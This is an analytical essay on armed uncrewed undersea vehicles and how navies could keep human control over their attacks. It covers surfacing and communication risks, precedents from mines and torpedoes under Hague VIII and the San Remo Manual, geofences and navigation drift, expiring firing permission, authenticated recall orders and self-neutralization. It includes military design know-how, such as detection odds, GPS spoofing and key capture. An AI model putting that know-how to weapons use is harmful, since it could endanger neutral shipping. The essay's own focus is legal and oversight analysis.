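Designers could program the vehicle to surface whenever it detects the sound of a possible target, instead of waiting for a scheduled window. If it needs 10 minutes to reach the surface and officers need another 15 to answer, the reply arrives with 18 minutes left. However, the frigate is only about 5 kilometres away when the mast breaks the surface, and it passes almost directly overhead while the vehicle waits. The vehicle would get a human decision, but it would quite possibly be attacked with a torpedo.

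A buoy is less dangerous. American attack submarines in the 1990s carried expendable buoys that could send a message by satellite. An uncrewed vehicle could release one, move away and listen for the reply on VLF radio, so the vehicle itself would never have to transmit. If the buoy waited 20 minutes before transmitting, a vehicle travelling at 5 knots would be about 3 kilometres away. But the wait takes up nearly half of the crossing time, the vehicle can carry only a limited number of buoys, and the enemy may still learn that something is in the area.

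Shadowing the target until the next window might work against a slow submarine. It would fail against the frigate, because a vehicle with a top speed of even 12 knots falls behind a ship doing 15, and running at top speed is noisy and drains the battery. A navy could also keep the decision with a person by sending the vehicle unarmed and having it report targets to a crewed submarine or aircraft. But the vehicle would then lose much of its military value in places that crewed forces cannot safely reach, and the target may be gone before anyone else arrives.

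The best general argument that permission need not be given before launch comes from *Next-Generation Unmanned Undersea Systems* (2016), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Secretary. The board criticized the US Navy for treating uncrewed vehicles like submarines, which have to stay hidden at all times. It argued that a navy can accept more risk when nobody is aboard. The vehicle can surface periodically to contact a remote human supervisor by radio, so it needs less autonomy. The board acknowledged that surfacing makes discovery more likely, but considered the risk acceptable for cheap vehicles in large numbers.

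That reasoning is weaker for the biggest Chinese craft, which no navy could treat as expendable. An enemy that captured one might also recover its library of ship signatures. Periodic supervision also falls short of approving each attack. Still, the panel shows that navies choose to require constant stealth and could relax that requirement. The National Academies' *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) similarly treats greater autonomy as one of several "work-arounds" for poor underwater communication.

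Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that the alternatives work worst in a major war. The enemy will jam satellite links and search for masts, and a vehicle that comes up for instructions on every contact may not survive long enough to attack. Sam Tangredi, a retired captain who teaches at the US Naval War College, argues that uncrewed systems in wartime will need to make lethal decisions without direct human input, according to Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*. One of his examples is the Triton, an aircraft, so his argument doesn't depend on the difficulty of communicating underwater.

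The strength of this argument depends on how often an officer would say no. Let *p* be the chance that an officer would rightly refuse if asked, *H* the harm the refusal would prevent, and *C* the expected loss from asking, including lost vehicles and missed targets. Asking is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. When the target is a submarine in a declared war zone with no friendly or neutral submarines nearby, *p* may be tiny and delegation makes sense. In a crisis that has not yet become a war, or in a strait full of merchant ships, both *p* and *H* are much larger. They also grow during a long patrol because, as UNIDIR points out, political objectives can change or the conflict can end while the vehicle is still waiting.

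The legal duty to verify targets means this calculation is not entirely up to the navy. If it is feasible for the vehicle to come up and request permission to fire on a particular mission, a commander needs a good reason not to program it to do so.

Even if the vehicle has to decide by itself at the moment of attack, the commander may not have to give permission before it leaves the pier. If the vehicle sails with its torpedoes locked and comes up every 12 hours, the commander can give, renew or withdraw permission each time, using information at most 12 hours old even on the ninth day of a patrol. A short VLF message could also unlock the torpedoes without the vehicle transmitting anything.

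Permission before launch is strictly necessary only if the vehicle cannot receive messages either. It might have to stay too deep to receive them, or the enemy might have destroyed the shore stations, whose huge antennas are easy to find. A navy might also not let the vehicle accept firing orders by radio, for fear that the enemy could forge one. These conditions are realistic in a war between major powers, but much less so on a peacetime patrol or in the first days of a crisis.

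### Crewed submarines

Crewed submarines work under nearly the same limits. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association, their captains traditionally receive a commander's guidance and make their own plan, with very little two-way communication. A submarine that needs to report may leave its station and transmit from a safe distance. UNIDIR calls limited communication one of the oldest challenges in naval warfare and the reason navies historically gave their commanders so much autonomy.

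Suppose a navy orders a crewed submarine to spend ten days sinking enemy frigates in a strait. The navy gives permission to fire before the submarine leaves, and headquarters will not know about each ship before the torpedo hits it. Lack of contact with headquarters is therefore not enough by itself to object to armed uncrewed vehicles, because crewed submarines can operate the same way.

Headquarters relies on a captain to judge whether an order makes sense for the ship in front of the submarine. An uncrewed vehicle only applies the conditions in its software. A frigate of the right type might drift into the patrol area with its main engines stopped and a white flag flying, but with a generator still running whose sound matches the vehicle's sound library. A captain who raises the periscope can see that the crew is trying to surrender, and hold fire. The vehicle can do the same only if someone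 anticipated this case and gave it a sensor that could recognize it. UNIDIR wrote in 2015 that detecting the various ways a ship can signal surrender was still a significant technical challenge. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but a vehicle listening at depth can rely only on sound.

A captain can also call off the attack at any point before the torpedo leaves the tube. Even without a radio link, a crewed submarine can therefore meet China's condition that people can suspend a weapon "at any time", at least until it fires.

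Captains make mistakes. They get tired, and they may fire at a doubtful contact because they fear for their crew, a pressure absent on an uncrewed vehicle. Good software might well make fewer errors on routine contacts. But a captain who sinks the wrong ship can explain what the crew heard and why they fired, and can face a court. If an uncrewed vehicle made the same mistake, investigators would have to divide responsibility among the commander, the engineers and the officers who approved the signature library.

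Headquarters often cannot make the final decision to fire because underwater communication is limited. Nobody at the scene can make it either, because the vehicles have no crew. Navies leave people off for sensible reasons unrelated to communication: to save money, to keep the vehicles at sea for longer and to avoid risking a crew.

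## Torpedoes and mines: the older law of weapons that act after release

Navies have used weapons with nobody aboard for centuries. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) starts with fireships, which crews packed with gunpowder, set alight and left to drift into an enemy fleet. Torpedoes and automatic mines followed in the nineteenth century. A navy could therefore argue that a vehicle authorized before launch to fire is only a new version of something the law already accepts. The strength of that argument depends largely on what a person knows when releasing each weapon.

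### What the commander knows at release

When a submarine captain fires a homing torpedo, the crew has already found a ship and the captain has judged it to be an enemy. At 40 knots the torpedo covers 10 kilometres in about 8 minutes. It may still home in on the wrong ship, but the captain usually knows roughly what else is nearby.

An officer who lays a sea mine knows where it will explode, but not when or which ship will set it off. The commander of an armed vehicle on patrol doesn't know the exact place either, only the type of target and the outer limits of the mission.

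| Weapon | Target | Place | Time until the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | A ship the crew has found | Within a few kilometres | Minutes |
| Contact mine | Any ship that touches it | A fixed point | Up to months |
| Encapsulated torpedo mine | Any submarine that comes close enough | Near a fixed point | Up to months |
| Vehicle on a ten-day patrol | Any ship that matches the target class | Anywhere in the patrol area | Up to ten days |

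The vehicle is comparable to a mine in how long it can act after release, but much less so in the area it can cover. If it can detect ships 10 kilometres away and lies still, it covers about 314 square kilometres. At 5 knots it travels some 2,200 kilometres in ten days and could search 45,000 square kilometres, provided it never crossed its own path. The difference is very large in the open sea, but in a strait 15 kilometres wide, a mine with the same sonar would detect nearly every ship that the vehicle would.

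### How an encapsulated torpedo mine works

The older weapon most like an armed undersea vehicle is a mine that contains a torpedo. The US Navy's version was the Mk 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo". It was the navy's standard anti-submarine mine during the Cold War, according to the VP-4 Association's *mk 60 captor mine*. Aircraft or submarines laid it in deep water.

The US Navy patent *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system* (Sondheimer, 1974) describes how a weapon of this kind works. Soon after the mine enters the water, its anchor separates and the capsule floats upright on a mooring at a set depth. Detectors on the casing listen without emitting sound. When they pick up a possible target, an active sonar switches on to classify it. The casing then opens and releases a torpedo that finds the target by itself.

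These are the same steps the vehicle in the strait follows when it detects, classifies, decides and fires, and no person approves the individual attack. CAPTOR could tell submarines from surface ships by their sound, and it released its torpedo only at submerged targets. Nasu and Letts describe the target as a hostile submarine, but the VP-4 Association mentions only CAPTOR's ability to distinguish submarines from ships. If CAPTOR could not recognize nationality, the navy had to keep its own submarines away and hope that neutral ones stayed away too.

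Such a simple test was tolerable because nearly all submarines are warships. A vehicle that targets frigates has a harder task because it must distinguish an enemy frigate from tankers, ferries, coastguard ships and other navies' frigates, some of which may have the same engines.

The US Navy has retired CAPTOR. Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* describes Hammerhead, which uses the newer Mk 54 torpedo, as its intended replacement. Marine Technology News reported in 2023 that China might have as many as thirty types of mine, including similar encapsulated torpedo mines, but this is an outside estimate.

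CAPTOR could not move. Another American weapon, the Submarine Launched Mobile Mine, can travel by itself, but only to a location its users have already chosen, where it waits for a surface target. A homing torpedo can move and search at the same time, but only for minutes. An armed vehicle is new mainly because it can do both at once for days.

### The 1907 Hague Convention

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid many contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and these endangered commercial shipping. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII. The convention, as published by the U.S. State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored ones must become harmless as soon as they break loose. It also bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after "they have missed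 their mark".

Navies that use anchored contact mines must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". They must also do their utmost to remove their mines after the war.

The one-hour rule is an early limit based on loss of control. If states applied it to armed vehicles, a vehicle that dived for twelve hours would have to lock its torpedoes after the first hour. The comparison is rather harsh, because a drifting mine goes wherever the current takes it, while a working vehicle can stay in its area. The convention sets no such deadline for anchored mines.

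Hague VIII probably binds China, at least formally. The entry for the *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records that China joined on 10 May 1917 and shows no reservation or withdrawal. The convention stays in force for a party that has not withdrawn. The Republic of China joined it 32 years before the People's Republic was founded, and the database shows no separate confirmation from Beijing, but a change of government does not normally end a state's treaties.

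The convention would still rarely apply to a war involving China. Under Article 7, it applies only if every country fighting is a party. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom are on the Dutch list, but Russia, Australia, the Philippines and South Korea are not. The convention could apply to a war between China, Japan and the United States, but it would stop applying if a country outside it joined the fighting.

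Haines (2014) finds in *1907 Hague Convention VIII* that the convention has never strictly applied in any war and strictly covers only automatic contact mines. The CAPTOR mine, which reacts to sound, falls outside those rules, as would most modern mines that an uncrewed vehicle might lay.

The convention matters more for its influence on customary law, which binds China in any case. Nasu and Letts point out that states have applied its basic restrictions to naval mines in general. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken customary law by mining Nicaraguan harbours without notice. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* (2026) cites that ruling in its analysis of Iran's reported mining of the Strait of Hormuz.

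### The San Remo Manual

The ICRC's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) covers far more than the 1907 text. Legal experts wrote it, and it is not a treaty. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, who later left the group updating the manual, writes in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* that many people think it reflects customary law, though it contains some errors.

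Its torpedo rule resembles the one from 1907: a torpedo must sink or otherwise become harmless at the end of its run. Its rules on mines are more detailed. A navy must:

- record where it lays them
- keep them out of neutral waters
- provide safe alternative routes for neutral shipping
- make sure they neutralize themselves if they break loose or the navy otherwise loses control of them.

The manual also requires a navy to give notice when it lays armed mines or arms mines already in place, unless the mines "can only detonate against vessels which are military objectives". A mine that reliably attacked only enemy submarines would fit this exception, but CAPTOR would not if it could also attack a neutral submarine.

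The general rules on attacks apply to all these weapons. An attacker may not strike a neutral merchant ship just because it is sailing to an enemy port. The ship loses its protection only through its own conduct, such as acting as an auxiliary to the enemy's forces. If the attacker only suspects the ship of carrying contraband or breaching a blockade, it may attack only after the ship has been warned and has clearly refused to stop or resisted a search. A submerged vehicle could hardly give that warning or judge the response, so a navy would be wise to leave merchant ships out of the vehicle's target class.

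Declaring a danger zone does not release a navy from these duties. Under the San Remo Manual, the same law applies inside and outside the zone, and the navy must give neutral ships safe passage where the zone seriously blocks access to neutral ports. The manual also forbids attacks in neutral waters, even against an enemy frigate.

The manual also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that civilian harm would be excessive. With a mine, usually nobody is there to notice. States have tolerated that problem for over a century, which supports the case for armed uncrewed vehicles, but they have also placed restrictions on mines that they do not place on crewed submarines.

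### Warship, torpedo or mine

Which of these rules apply to an armed vehicle depends partly on how the law classifies it. Nasu and Letts examine three possibilities without choosing one. A vehicle designed for a single attack would probably count as a torpedo, but a recoverable one probably would not, even though it could endanger innocent ships in the same way. If a vehicle that can search for days did count as a torpedo, lawyers would have to decide when it had "missed" or finished its run. The end of its authorized mission would be a sensible answer.

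A vehicle that lies on the seabed and waits for ships looks more like a mine than a torpedo, but it is unclear whether the law on mines covers a craft that can move away and return to port.

The third possibility, that the vehicle is a warship, would give a navy the most freedom. Only warships may carry out attacks, search merchant ships and enforce a blockade in their own right. They also have rights of passage through foreign waters, which torpedoes and mines lack. The usual definition of a warship requires a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, which on a plain reading excludes an uncrewed vehicle.

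Heintschel von Heinegg argues that the definition of a warship does not require people on board, because its purpose is to ensure military discipline and prevent a return to privateering, in which governments let private crews attack enemy shipping. The Newport Manual, a newer restatement of the law that the US Naval War College publishes, accordingly lets a state designate an uncrewed craft as a warship. Some of the experts updating the San Remo Manual have opposed treating certain uncrewed craft as warships.

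According to James Kraska's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the new edition adds that a vessel operating "independently of human decision-making" may still be under an officer's command. Its crew can serve on another ship or ashore. But under the manual, the expendable explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine have used are weapons, not warships.

Command in this sense is much weaker than China's idea of control. An officer in Qingdao who could not reach a vehicle for twelve hours could still command it for legal purposes, but could not suspend it "at any time". The Newport Manual is also unlikely to settle the matter for China. Kraska names nine authors for the first edition, from Germany, Australia, Japan, India, Britain and the United States, and presents the manual partly as a way to align the legal policies of the US Navy and its allies.

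Nasu and Letts write that if an armed vehicle is not a warship, a warship must launch it and keep enough control over it, or its use of force would be limited to self-defence. A Chinese mothership might meet that condition if it stayed in contact with the vehicle. The condition would be harder to meet for a vehicle that left from a pier and then went silent for days.

### The argument from precedent

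Supporters of armed vehicles can point out that governments chose in 1907 to regulate automatic mines rather than ban them. Navies have since used weapons that attack when a machine detects a ship, without anyone approving the target. A contact mine will sink a hospital ship as readily as a destroyer, so a vehicle that compares a ship's sound with a library of known sounds should be more selective. The vehicle also returns at the end of its patrol, whereas a mine can remain dangerous long after a war.

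Governments accepted mines grudgingly, though. According to the convention's preamble, they regulated contact mines because it was "impossible to forbid" them. They also attached conditions that depend on a mine staying where it is. Ships that have been warned can avoid a minefield, and the navy that laid it can provide a route around it. A navy cannot mark a moving vehicle's position on a chart, and announcing the whole patrol area would tell the enemy where to look.

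CAPTOR distinguished submarines from ships, and mines that can attack only military objectives need no notice, so critics go too far if they say that mines never select their targets or always come with a warning. Armed undersea vehicles differ from mines in how broad a range of targets they can select from and how much sea they cover. CAPTOR is a fairly close precedent for a vehicle that attacks only submarines in a small area, but it gives little support for one that may attack any enemy warship in the East China Sea for ninety days.

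A navy that cites mines as a precedent should accept comparable conditions, including limits on area and time, a record of what the weapon did, and protection for neutral shipping. The precedent can show that an attack without a human present is not automatically unlawful, but it is not evidence that a particular vehicle will recognize the right ship.

The precedent is also awkward for China because a mine can be lawful even if nobody can switch it off, but such a mine would fail China's test for an acceptable autonomous weapon. Some mines come closer to passing because coded sound signals can turn them on and off, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines*. China could answer that its 2022 paper does not cover mines because they are not "platforms", but that answer would not work for an armed vehicle.

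### A vehicle that only lays mines

With a minelayer such as the AJX002, the mines select the targets, so the navy's main duties concern where the vehicle lays the mines and what they will attack.

A navy could partly reconcile the AJX002's official role of "covert emplacement for blockade" with the duty to give notice. The San Remo Manual's notification rule covers laying armed mines and arming mines already laid, so a vehicle could secretly lay unarmed mines and the navy could announce them when it armed them. The navy would also have to declare the blockade publicly, and the blockade could not close neutral ports. Secretly placing even unarmed mines in another country's territorial sea in peacetime would violate its sovereignty.

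Iran reportedly laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz at night from small boats without mapping them, and some drifted, according to Just Security. Keeping records might be easier with an uncrewed minelayer than with a crew, because software can log the position of every mine automatically. But a submerged vehicle cannot use satellite navigation, so its estimate of its own position may be wrong by the time it reaches the minefield. If it sinks before reporting, the log is lost.

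The navy would then know only where it had told the vehicle to go. Self-neutralization would limit the danger, as it did off North Vietnam. Most American mines there had made themselves safe before the 1973 clearance operation, according to War on the Rocks. Until the mines expired, though, the navy could not reliably tell neutral ships which waters to avoid. It could reduce this risk by requiring the vehicle to report its position before and after releasing any mines.

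## Geofences, time limits and abort options

A vehicle that cannot contact its operators can still follow rules that people set before launch. The older law of the sea already relies on such rules, for example by requiring a torpedo to become harmless at the end of its run. For an armed undersea vehicle, the main controls are a geofence (a boundary set in its software), a time limit on its permission to fire, and a way to abort an attack or the whole mission after launch. Each replaces part of what an officer watching the attack would do.

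### Who has proposed these limits

*Limits on autonomy in weapon systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, finds that armed forces already restrict where, when and for how long their autonomous weapons operate. Some of these weapons also deactivate themselves, cancel the mission or self-destruct if they encounter a situation they weren't programmed for. SIPRI supports such limits but concludes that they can only supplement human judgment.

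The ICRC (2022) seeks limits on duration, area and scale partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". On this view, a small area and a short period are useful because a commander can foresee most of what might happen within them. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes a legal duty to control the time, duration and location of use for much the same reason.

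Under the December 2025 draft by the UN expert group (the GGE on LAWS), states should restrict the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself, and should keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter". They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. Because of the "or", a state could satisfy that provision with a timer alone, even if no person could intervene. The adopted report differs considerably from this draft.

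An earlier Franco-German proposal has a different loophole. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) reports that France and Germany suggested communication links and the ability to deactivate a weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible". A navy might claim this exception for every submerged vehicle. But a vehicle can usually make contact by coming up, at some risk of discovery, so the exception should cover only cases where it cannot receive a message.

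No public Chinese source describes a geofence or a time limit on permission to fire for an armed undersea vehicle. Sullivan summarizes Chinese concepts in which a parent ship sends vehicles to search designated areas for submarines, or a navy places them near ports and waterways to ambush submarines. These concepts limit where a vehicle looks for targets, but they do not necessarily prohibit it from firing outside that area.

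### Boundaries for the vehicle, the target and the torpedo

"Geofence" can mean a limit on where the vehicle may go, where a target must be, or where a torpedo may run. A navy needs all three because each prevents a different mistake.

Suppose a navy draws a box 40 kilometres on each side near a strait and programs a vehicle to stay inside it. The vehicle is 1 kilometre inside the eastern edge when its sonar detects a frigate 6 kilometres farther east. The vehicle could torpedo the frigate without leaving the box, even if the frigate were in neutral waters. A rule that the target must also be inside the box would prevent this attack.

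Even with that rule, the torpedo could explode outside the box. A frigate at 15 knots travels nearly 4 kilometres during a torpedo's 8-minute run of 10 kilometres, so it could be inside the box when the vehicle fires and outside when the torpedo hits. A torpedo that missed might also home in on another ship. The navy therefore has to limit the torpedo's run as well, either by setting a maximum distance or by making the torpedo shut down when it crosses a line.

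The vehicle also has to estimate the target's position. A sonar that only listens can measure the direction of a sound fairly well, but it usually has to listen from several places to work out the distance. Timing the echo of a sound pulse would be quicker, but the target would probably hear the pulse.

### Position error without satellite navigation

All these boundaries depend on the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Satellite signals do not reach vehicles under water, so most use dead reckoning, which starts from a known position and adds up every movement since.

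*AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes the usual navigation equipment. An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation, and its computer calculates speed, direction and position from them. A small constant error in the measured acceleration causes a growing error in speed and a position error that at first grows with the square of time. A Doppler velocity log reduces this problem by bouncing sound beams off the seabed and measuring the vehicle's speed over the ground directly from the change in the echoes' frequency. Software combines this speed with the inertial measurements.

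If a vehicle measures its speed well, much of the remaining error in its position is roughly proportional to the distance travelled. A heading error of 0.3 degrees, for example, puts it off to one side by about 0.5% of the distance. Salavasidis, Munafò and colleagues give a typical error of 0.1% to 2% for survey vehicles that travel in a straight line and can measure their speed over the ground, in *Terrain-Aided Navigation for Long-Range AUVs in Dynamic Under-Mapped Environments*. The best inertial systems can reduce this to less than 0.05% if the Doppler log tracks the seabed continuously. Those systems are bulky and use a lot of power, which matters less on a 50-tonne vehicle than on a small research craft.

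The table shows the uncorrected position error after 450 nautical miles (833 kilometres), the range of the Chinese export vehicle UUV-300CB. The safety margin is this error plus a 10-kilometre torpedo run. If the vehicle fires only when it is inside the 40-kilometre box and at least this far from its edge, neither the position error nor a long torpedo run should cause an explosion outside the box.

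| Error as a share of distance | Error after 833 km | Safety margin | Share of the box where the vehicle may fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.4 km | 10.4 km | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 km | 10.8 km | 21% |
| 0.5% | 4.2 km | 14.2 km | 9% |
| 2% | 16.7 km | 26.7 km | None |

These are typical errors, not maximums, so a careful planner would allow for more. If the planner doubled the 0.5% error, the vehicle could fire only within a square about 3 kilometres on each side. Shortening the torpedo's run enlarges that area more than better navigation does. With an error of 0.5% and a run of 5 kilometres, the vehicle could fire in 29% of the box.

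Deep water is a more serious problem because the Doppler log may not reach the seabed. The log on the British research vehicle that Salavasidis and colleagues studied had a reliable range of about 180 metres. On one mission of about 195 kilometres, the vehicle surfaced with a position error of 1.2 kilometres, most of which built up as it dived and climbed through strong currents. When the researchers replaced its speed over the ground with its speed through the water, to simulate a mission far above the seabed, the error from dead reckoning grew to 40 kilometres.

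A vehicle that measures only its speed through the water cannot measure how far the current is carrying it. Over the UUV-300CB's 90-hour endurance at 5 knots, a steady current of 0.1 metres per second would move the vehicle 32 kilometres. A geofence could therefore be fairly accurate in the shallow Taiwan Strait but nearly useless in the deep Philippine Sea, unless the vehicle could correct its position estimate.

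Test results are also hard to apply to longer missions. In trials of about 15 minutes each, *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026) found position errors of 5% to 10% of distance travelled, or about 100 metres per hour. Over a mission of 833 kilometres in 90 hours, the error would be at least 42 kilometres using the percentage, but only 9 using the hourly rate. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) considers dead reckoning alone unsuitable for long missions.

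Chinese engineers are working to reduce position errors in undersea navigation. *A DVL Aided Loosely Coupled Inertial Navigation Strategy for AUVs* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting the Doppler measurements for errors in the vehicle's estimated orientation, which slows the growth of position error on long missions. This would make a geofence more accurate, but the paper is about navigation and does not address control over weapons.

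### Correcting the position

The simplest correction is to surface for a satellite fix, which resets the position error to almost zero. A vehicle that did this every 12 hours at 5 knots would travel 111 kilometres between fixes. If its error grew by 0.5% of the distance travelled, it would reach only about 0.6 kilometres. The vehicle could also communicate while surfaced for the fix, which would avoid the added risk of discovery from surfacing separately.

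An enemy could broadcast false satellite signals, however, and the ICRC lists such spoofing among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. If the vehicle accepted a position that was 10 kilometres wrong, its boundary would in effect move 10 kilometres too. Software can reject a satellite position that differs from dead reckoning by more than the expected drift, but an enemy might evade this check by shifting the false position a little at a time.

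The vehicle can also compare the depth of the seabed below it with a map. In Salavasidis and colleagues' analysis, doing this with a 50-metre-grid map reduced the 40-kilometre error to a few hundred metres. They note that a global map from 2014 had a grid of about 920 metres near the equator, and that most of its depths were estimated, not measured. A navy could survey a strait in detail beforehand, but probably not a whole ocean.

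Whichever navigation method it uses, a vehicle should keep an estimate of how far off its calculated position might be. The area in which it may fire should shrink as that uncertainty grows, and its torpedoes should lock once no safe area is left. Without this rule, the vehicle might operate several kilometres outside its geofence while its software places it inside.

### Neutral ships inside the box

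An accurate geofence confines the weapon to an area but does not stop others from entering it. On land, armed forces can put up fences around an autonomous weapon. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or take measures to keep civilians out. SIPRI gives the example of air-defence units that use radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships to stay away.

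A vehicle that relies on secrecy can hardly warn ships by radio. Even if its navy gave up some of that secrecy and announced a danger zone, neutral ships might have good reasons to enter, especially if the zone covered the only route to a port.

Suppose 100 ships a day pass through the box. Over a ten-day patrol, about 1,000 ships could come within the vehicle's reach, and nearly all of them might be merchant ships. The navy could reduce the number by leaving the main shipping lane out of the firing area or choosing a quieter place. But ships leave lanes to avoid storms and collisions, and a neutral warship may choose its own route. The geofence therefore works best where few neutral ships pass, which is also where the navy has the least need for help telling ships apart.

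### Permission that expires

A time limit can end the patrol or only the permission to fire. The second kind is more useful if a human has to renew the permission during the mission. For example, a vehicle might leave with permission to fire for 12 hours and receive another 12 at each communication window. If the permission runs out without a renewal, the vehicle locks its torpedoes, a rule called authority expiry. It can still patrol and record sounds, and it can rearm if a valid renewal arrives later.

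The alternative is a vehicle that stays armed until someone tells it to stop. The two designs behave alike when messages get through, but very differently when an enemy jams the messages or a shore station fails.

| Situation | Armed until told to stop | Armed for 12 hours after each renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire, messages get through | Disarms at the next window | Disarms at the next window |
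| Ceasefire, no messages get through | Stays armed until the patrol ends | Disarms within 12 hours of the last renewal |
| War continues, no messages get through | Can keep attacking | Can no longer attack after 12 hours |

Authority expiry is clearly the safer design for preventing unwanted attacks, because a vehicle that receives no renewal loses its authority to attack, even if the navy does not know that its messages have failed. But an enemy could stop a whole group of vehicles from attacking by jamming their renewals. A navy that built the vehicles for a war without reliable communication would have a strong reason to reject the rule or set a very long time limit.

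Bad weather and equipment faults would also cause some renewals to fail. If each window had a 10% chance of failure, a vehicle with 20 windows in ten days would have an 88% chance of missing at least one. A navy could reduce the chance of an unwanted lapse to about 16% by letting the permission expire only after two missed windows in a row, but the vehicle might then stay armed for up to 24 hours after the last renewal. That may be reasonable in a declared war but is much harder to justify in a crisis.

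Time limits are easier than geofences to enforce under water. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than half a minute in ten days, whereas the vehicle's estimated position may drift by kilometres. The clock should be separate from the targeting software, preferably with its own switch that cuts power to the launch system, so that a software fault or restart cannot extend the permission to fire.

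How strict a time limit is depends on the length chosen. A ten-day limit would not restrict a UUV-300CB cruising continuously at 5 knots, because its battery would run out after 90 hours. The December 2025 UN draft sets no maximum duration and does not require anyone to renew permission. The time and area limits in the US directive likewise depend on what the commander intended. The 1907 rule that drifting mines must become harmless within an hour is unusual in giving a specific number.

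An officer who has renewed the same permission 15 times may also renew it again out of habit, without much thought. SIPRI reviews research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly, partly because they come to trust a machine that usually works. Requiring the officer to check the latest shipping reports and the political situation before each renewal would help, but the officer still could not see the next ship the vehicle might attack.

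### Recall orders and check-ins

SIPRI concludes that if changes after activation could invalidate the original plan, people need to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene during the attack. It makes an exception only for the most static and predictable situations. A quiet patch of deep ocean might qualify, but a busy strait probably would not.

A navy could recall a submerged vehicle with a one-way broadcast on very low frequency radio. A 100-bit command with a 256-bit authentication code would take less than two seconds to send at 200 bits per second. The vehicle cannot answer over the same radio, so the navy would have to repeat the order and would not know whether it had arrived.

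A vehicle that does not listen continuously can check for orders at scheduled times. If it checks every 12 hours and a ceasefire begins at a random time, the ceasefire order would reach it after 6 hours on average and 12 at worst. In 6 hours, a vehicle moving at 5 knots travels 56 kilometres and may have time to attack several ships.

Missed check-ins make the delay longer. If *W* is the time between check-ins and *m* is the chance that each one fails, the average delay is *W*/2 + *W* × *m*/(1 − *m*). With *W* at 12 hours, the average is 7.3 hours if 10% of check-ins fail and 18 hours if half fail. The delay also has no fixed maximum once check-ins can fail. An expiry time on the vehicle's authority sets one, because the vehicle then disarms even if the ceasefire order never arrives.

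Some ceasefires come with advance notice. If governments agree in the afternoon to stop fighting at midnight the next day, a navy whose vehicles check in every 12 hours has time to tell them beforehand. The delay between check-ins matters more when the navy unexpectedly learns, for example, that a neutral frigate has entered the area or that the sound library contains an error.

More frequent check-ins shorten the delay but make discovery more likely if the vehicle has to raise a mast. For illustration, the table assumes a 1% chance of discovery each time.

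| Time between check-ins | Average delay | Longest delay | Chance of discovery in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 10% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 18% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 70% |

The longest delays in the table hold only if every check-in works. None of these schedules would meet China's condition that people can suspend a weapon "at any time", although continuous radio reception would come close. In one of the Chinese Submarine Academy's example missions, the vehicle surfaces regularly, which would give the navy a chance to send a recall order, but no public Chinese source describes a recall procedure for an armed undersea vehicle.

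### False recall messages

An enemy that could imitate a recall order could send the vehicles home, so each order needs a code that only the navy can produce. The code should also depend on the date or a message number, so that the enemy cannot record a genuine recall and replay it later. Modern cryptography makes guessing a code practically impossible. The greater danger is that the enemy captures a vehicle and extracts its secret keys. Giving each vehicle different keys would limit the damage.

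A false recall ends a mission, but a false permission to fire could lead a vehicle to sink a neutral ship. The navy should therefore require stronger proof to arm a vehicle than to disarm it. For example, it could require codes from two officers to unlock the vehicle's torpedoes but accept a code from either officer to lock them. This would make a false recall somewhat easier, but that risk is worth taking in most situations short of a major war.

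### Self-neutralization and torpedoes already in the water

Self-neutralization means a weapon makes itself harmless without receiving an order. In a vehicle, the trigger could be an expired permission, a boundary crossing, too much uncertainty about its position, or damage to its sensors. The vehicle might then lock its torpedoes, return to port, or sink itself.

Locking the torpedoes is usually the best first response because it is reversible. A vehicle that sank itself after a brief sensor fault would leave batteries and explosives on the seabed, perhaps in a fishing ground, and investigators might lose its record of the mission. But a disarmed vehicle could drift ashore or be captured by an enemy, so a navy might still want it to sink eventually.

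These internal rules fail if the vehicle does not detect the error. A vehicle 10 kilometres outside its geofence will not neutralize itself if its software calculates that it is inside. A rule about uncertain targets will not trigger if the sonar classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong identification.

Once a torpedo is in the water, there are fewer ways to stop it, especially without a guidance wire, which the Submarine Academy's researchers consider impractical for an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle could in principle send an acoustic signal to shut the torpedo down, but the torpedo's own noise might drown out the signal, and the target might hear it. An officer ashore could almost never help, because if the vehicle checked in every 12 hours, the chance of a check-in during the torpedo's 8-minute run would be only about 1%.

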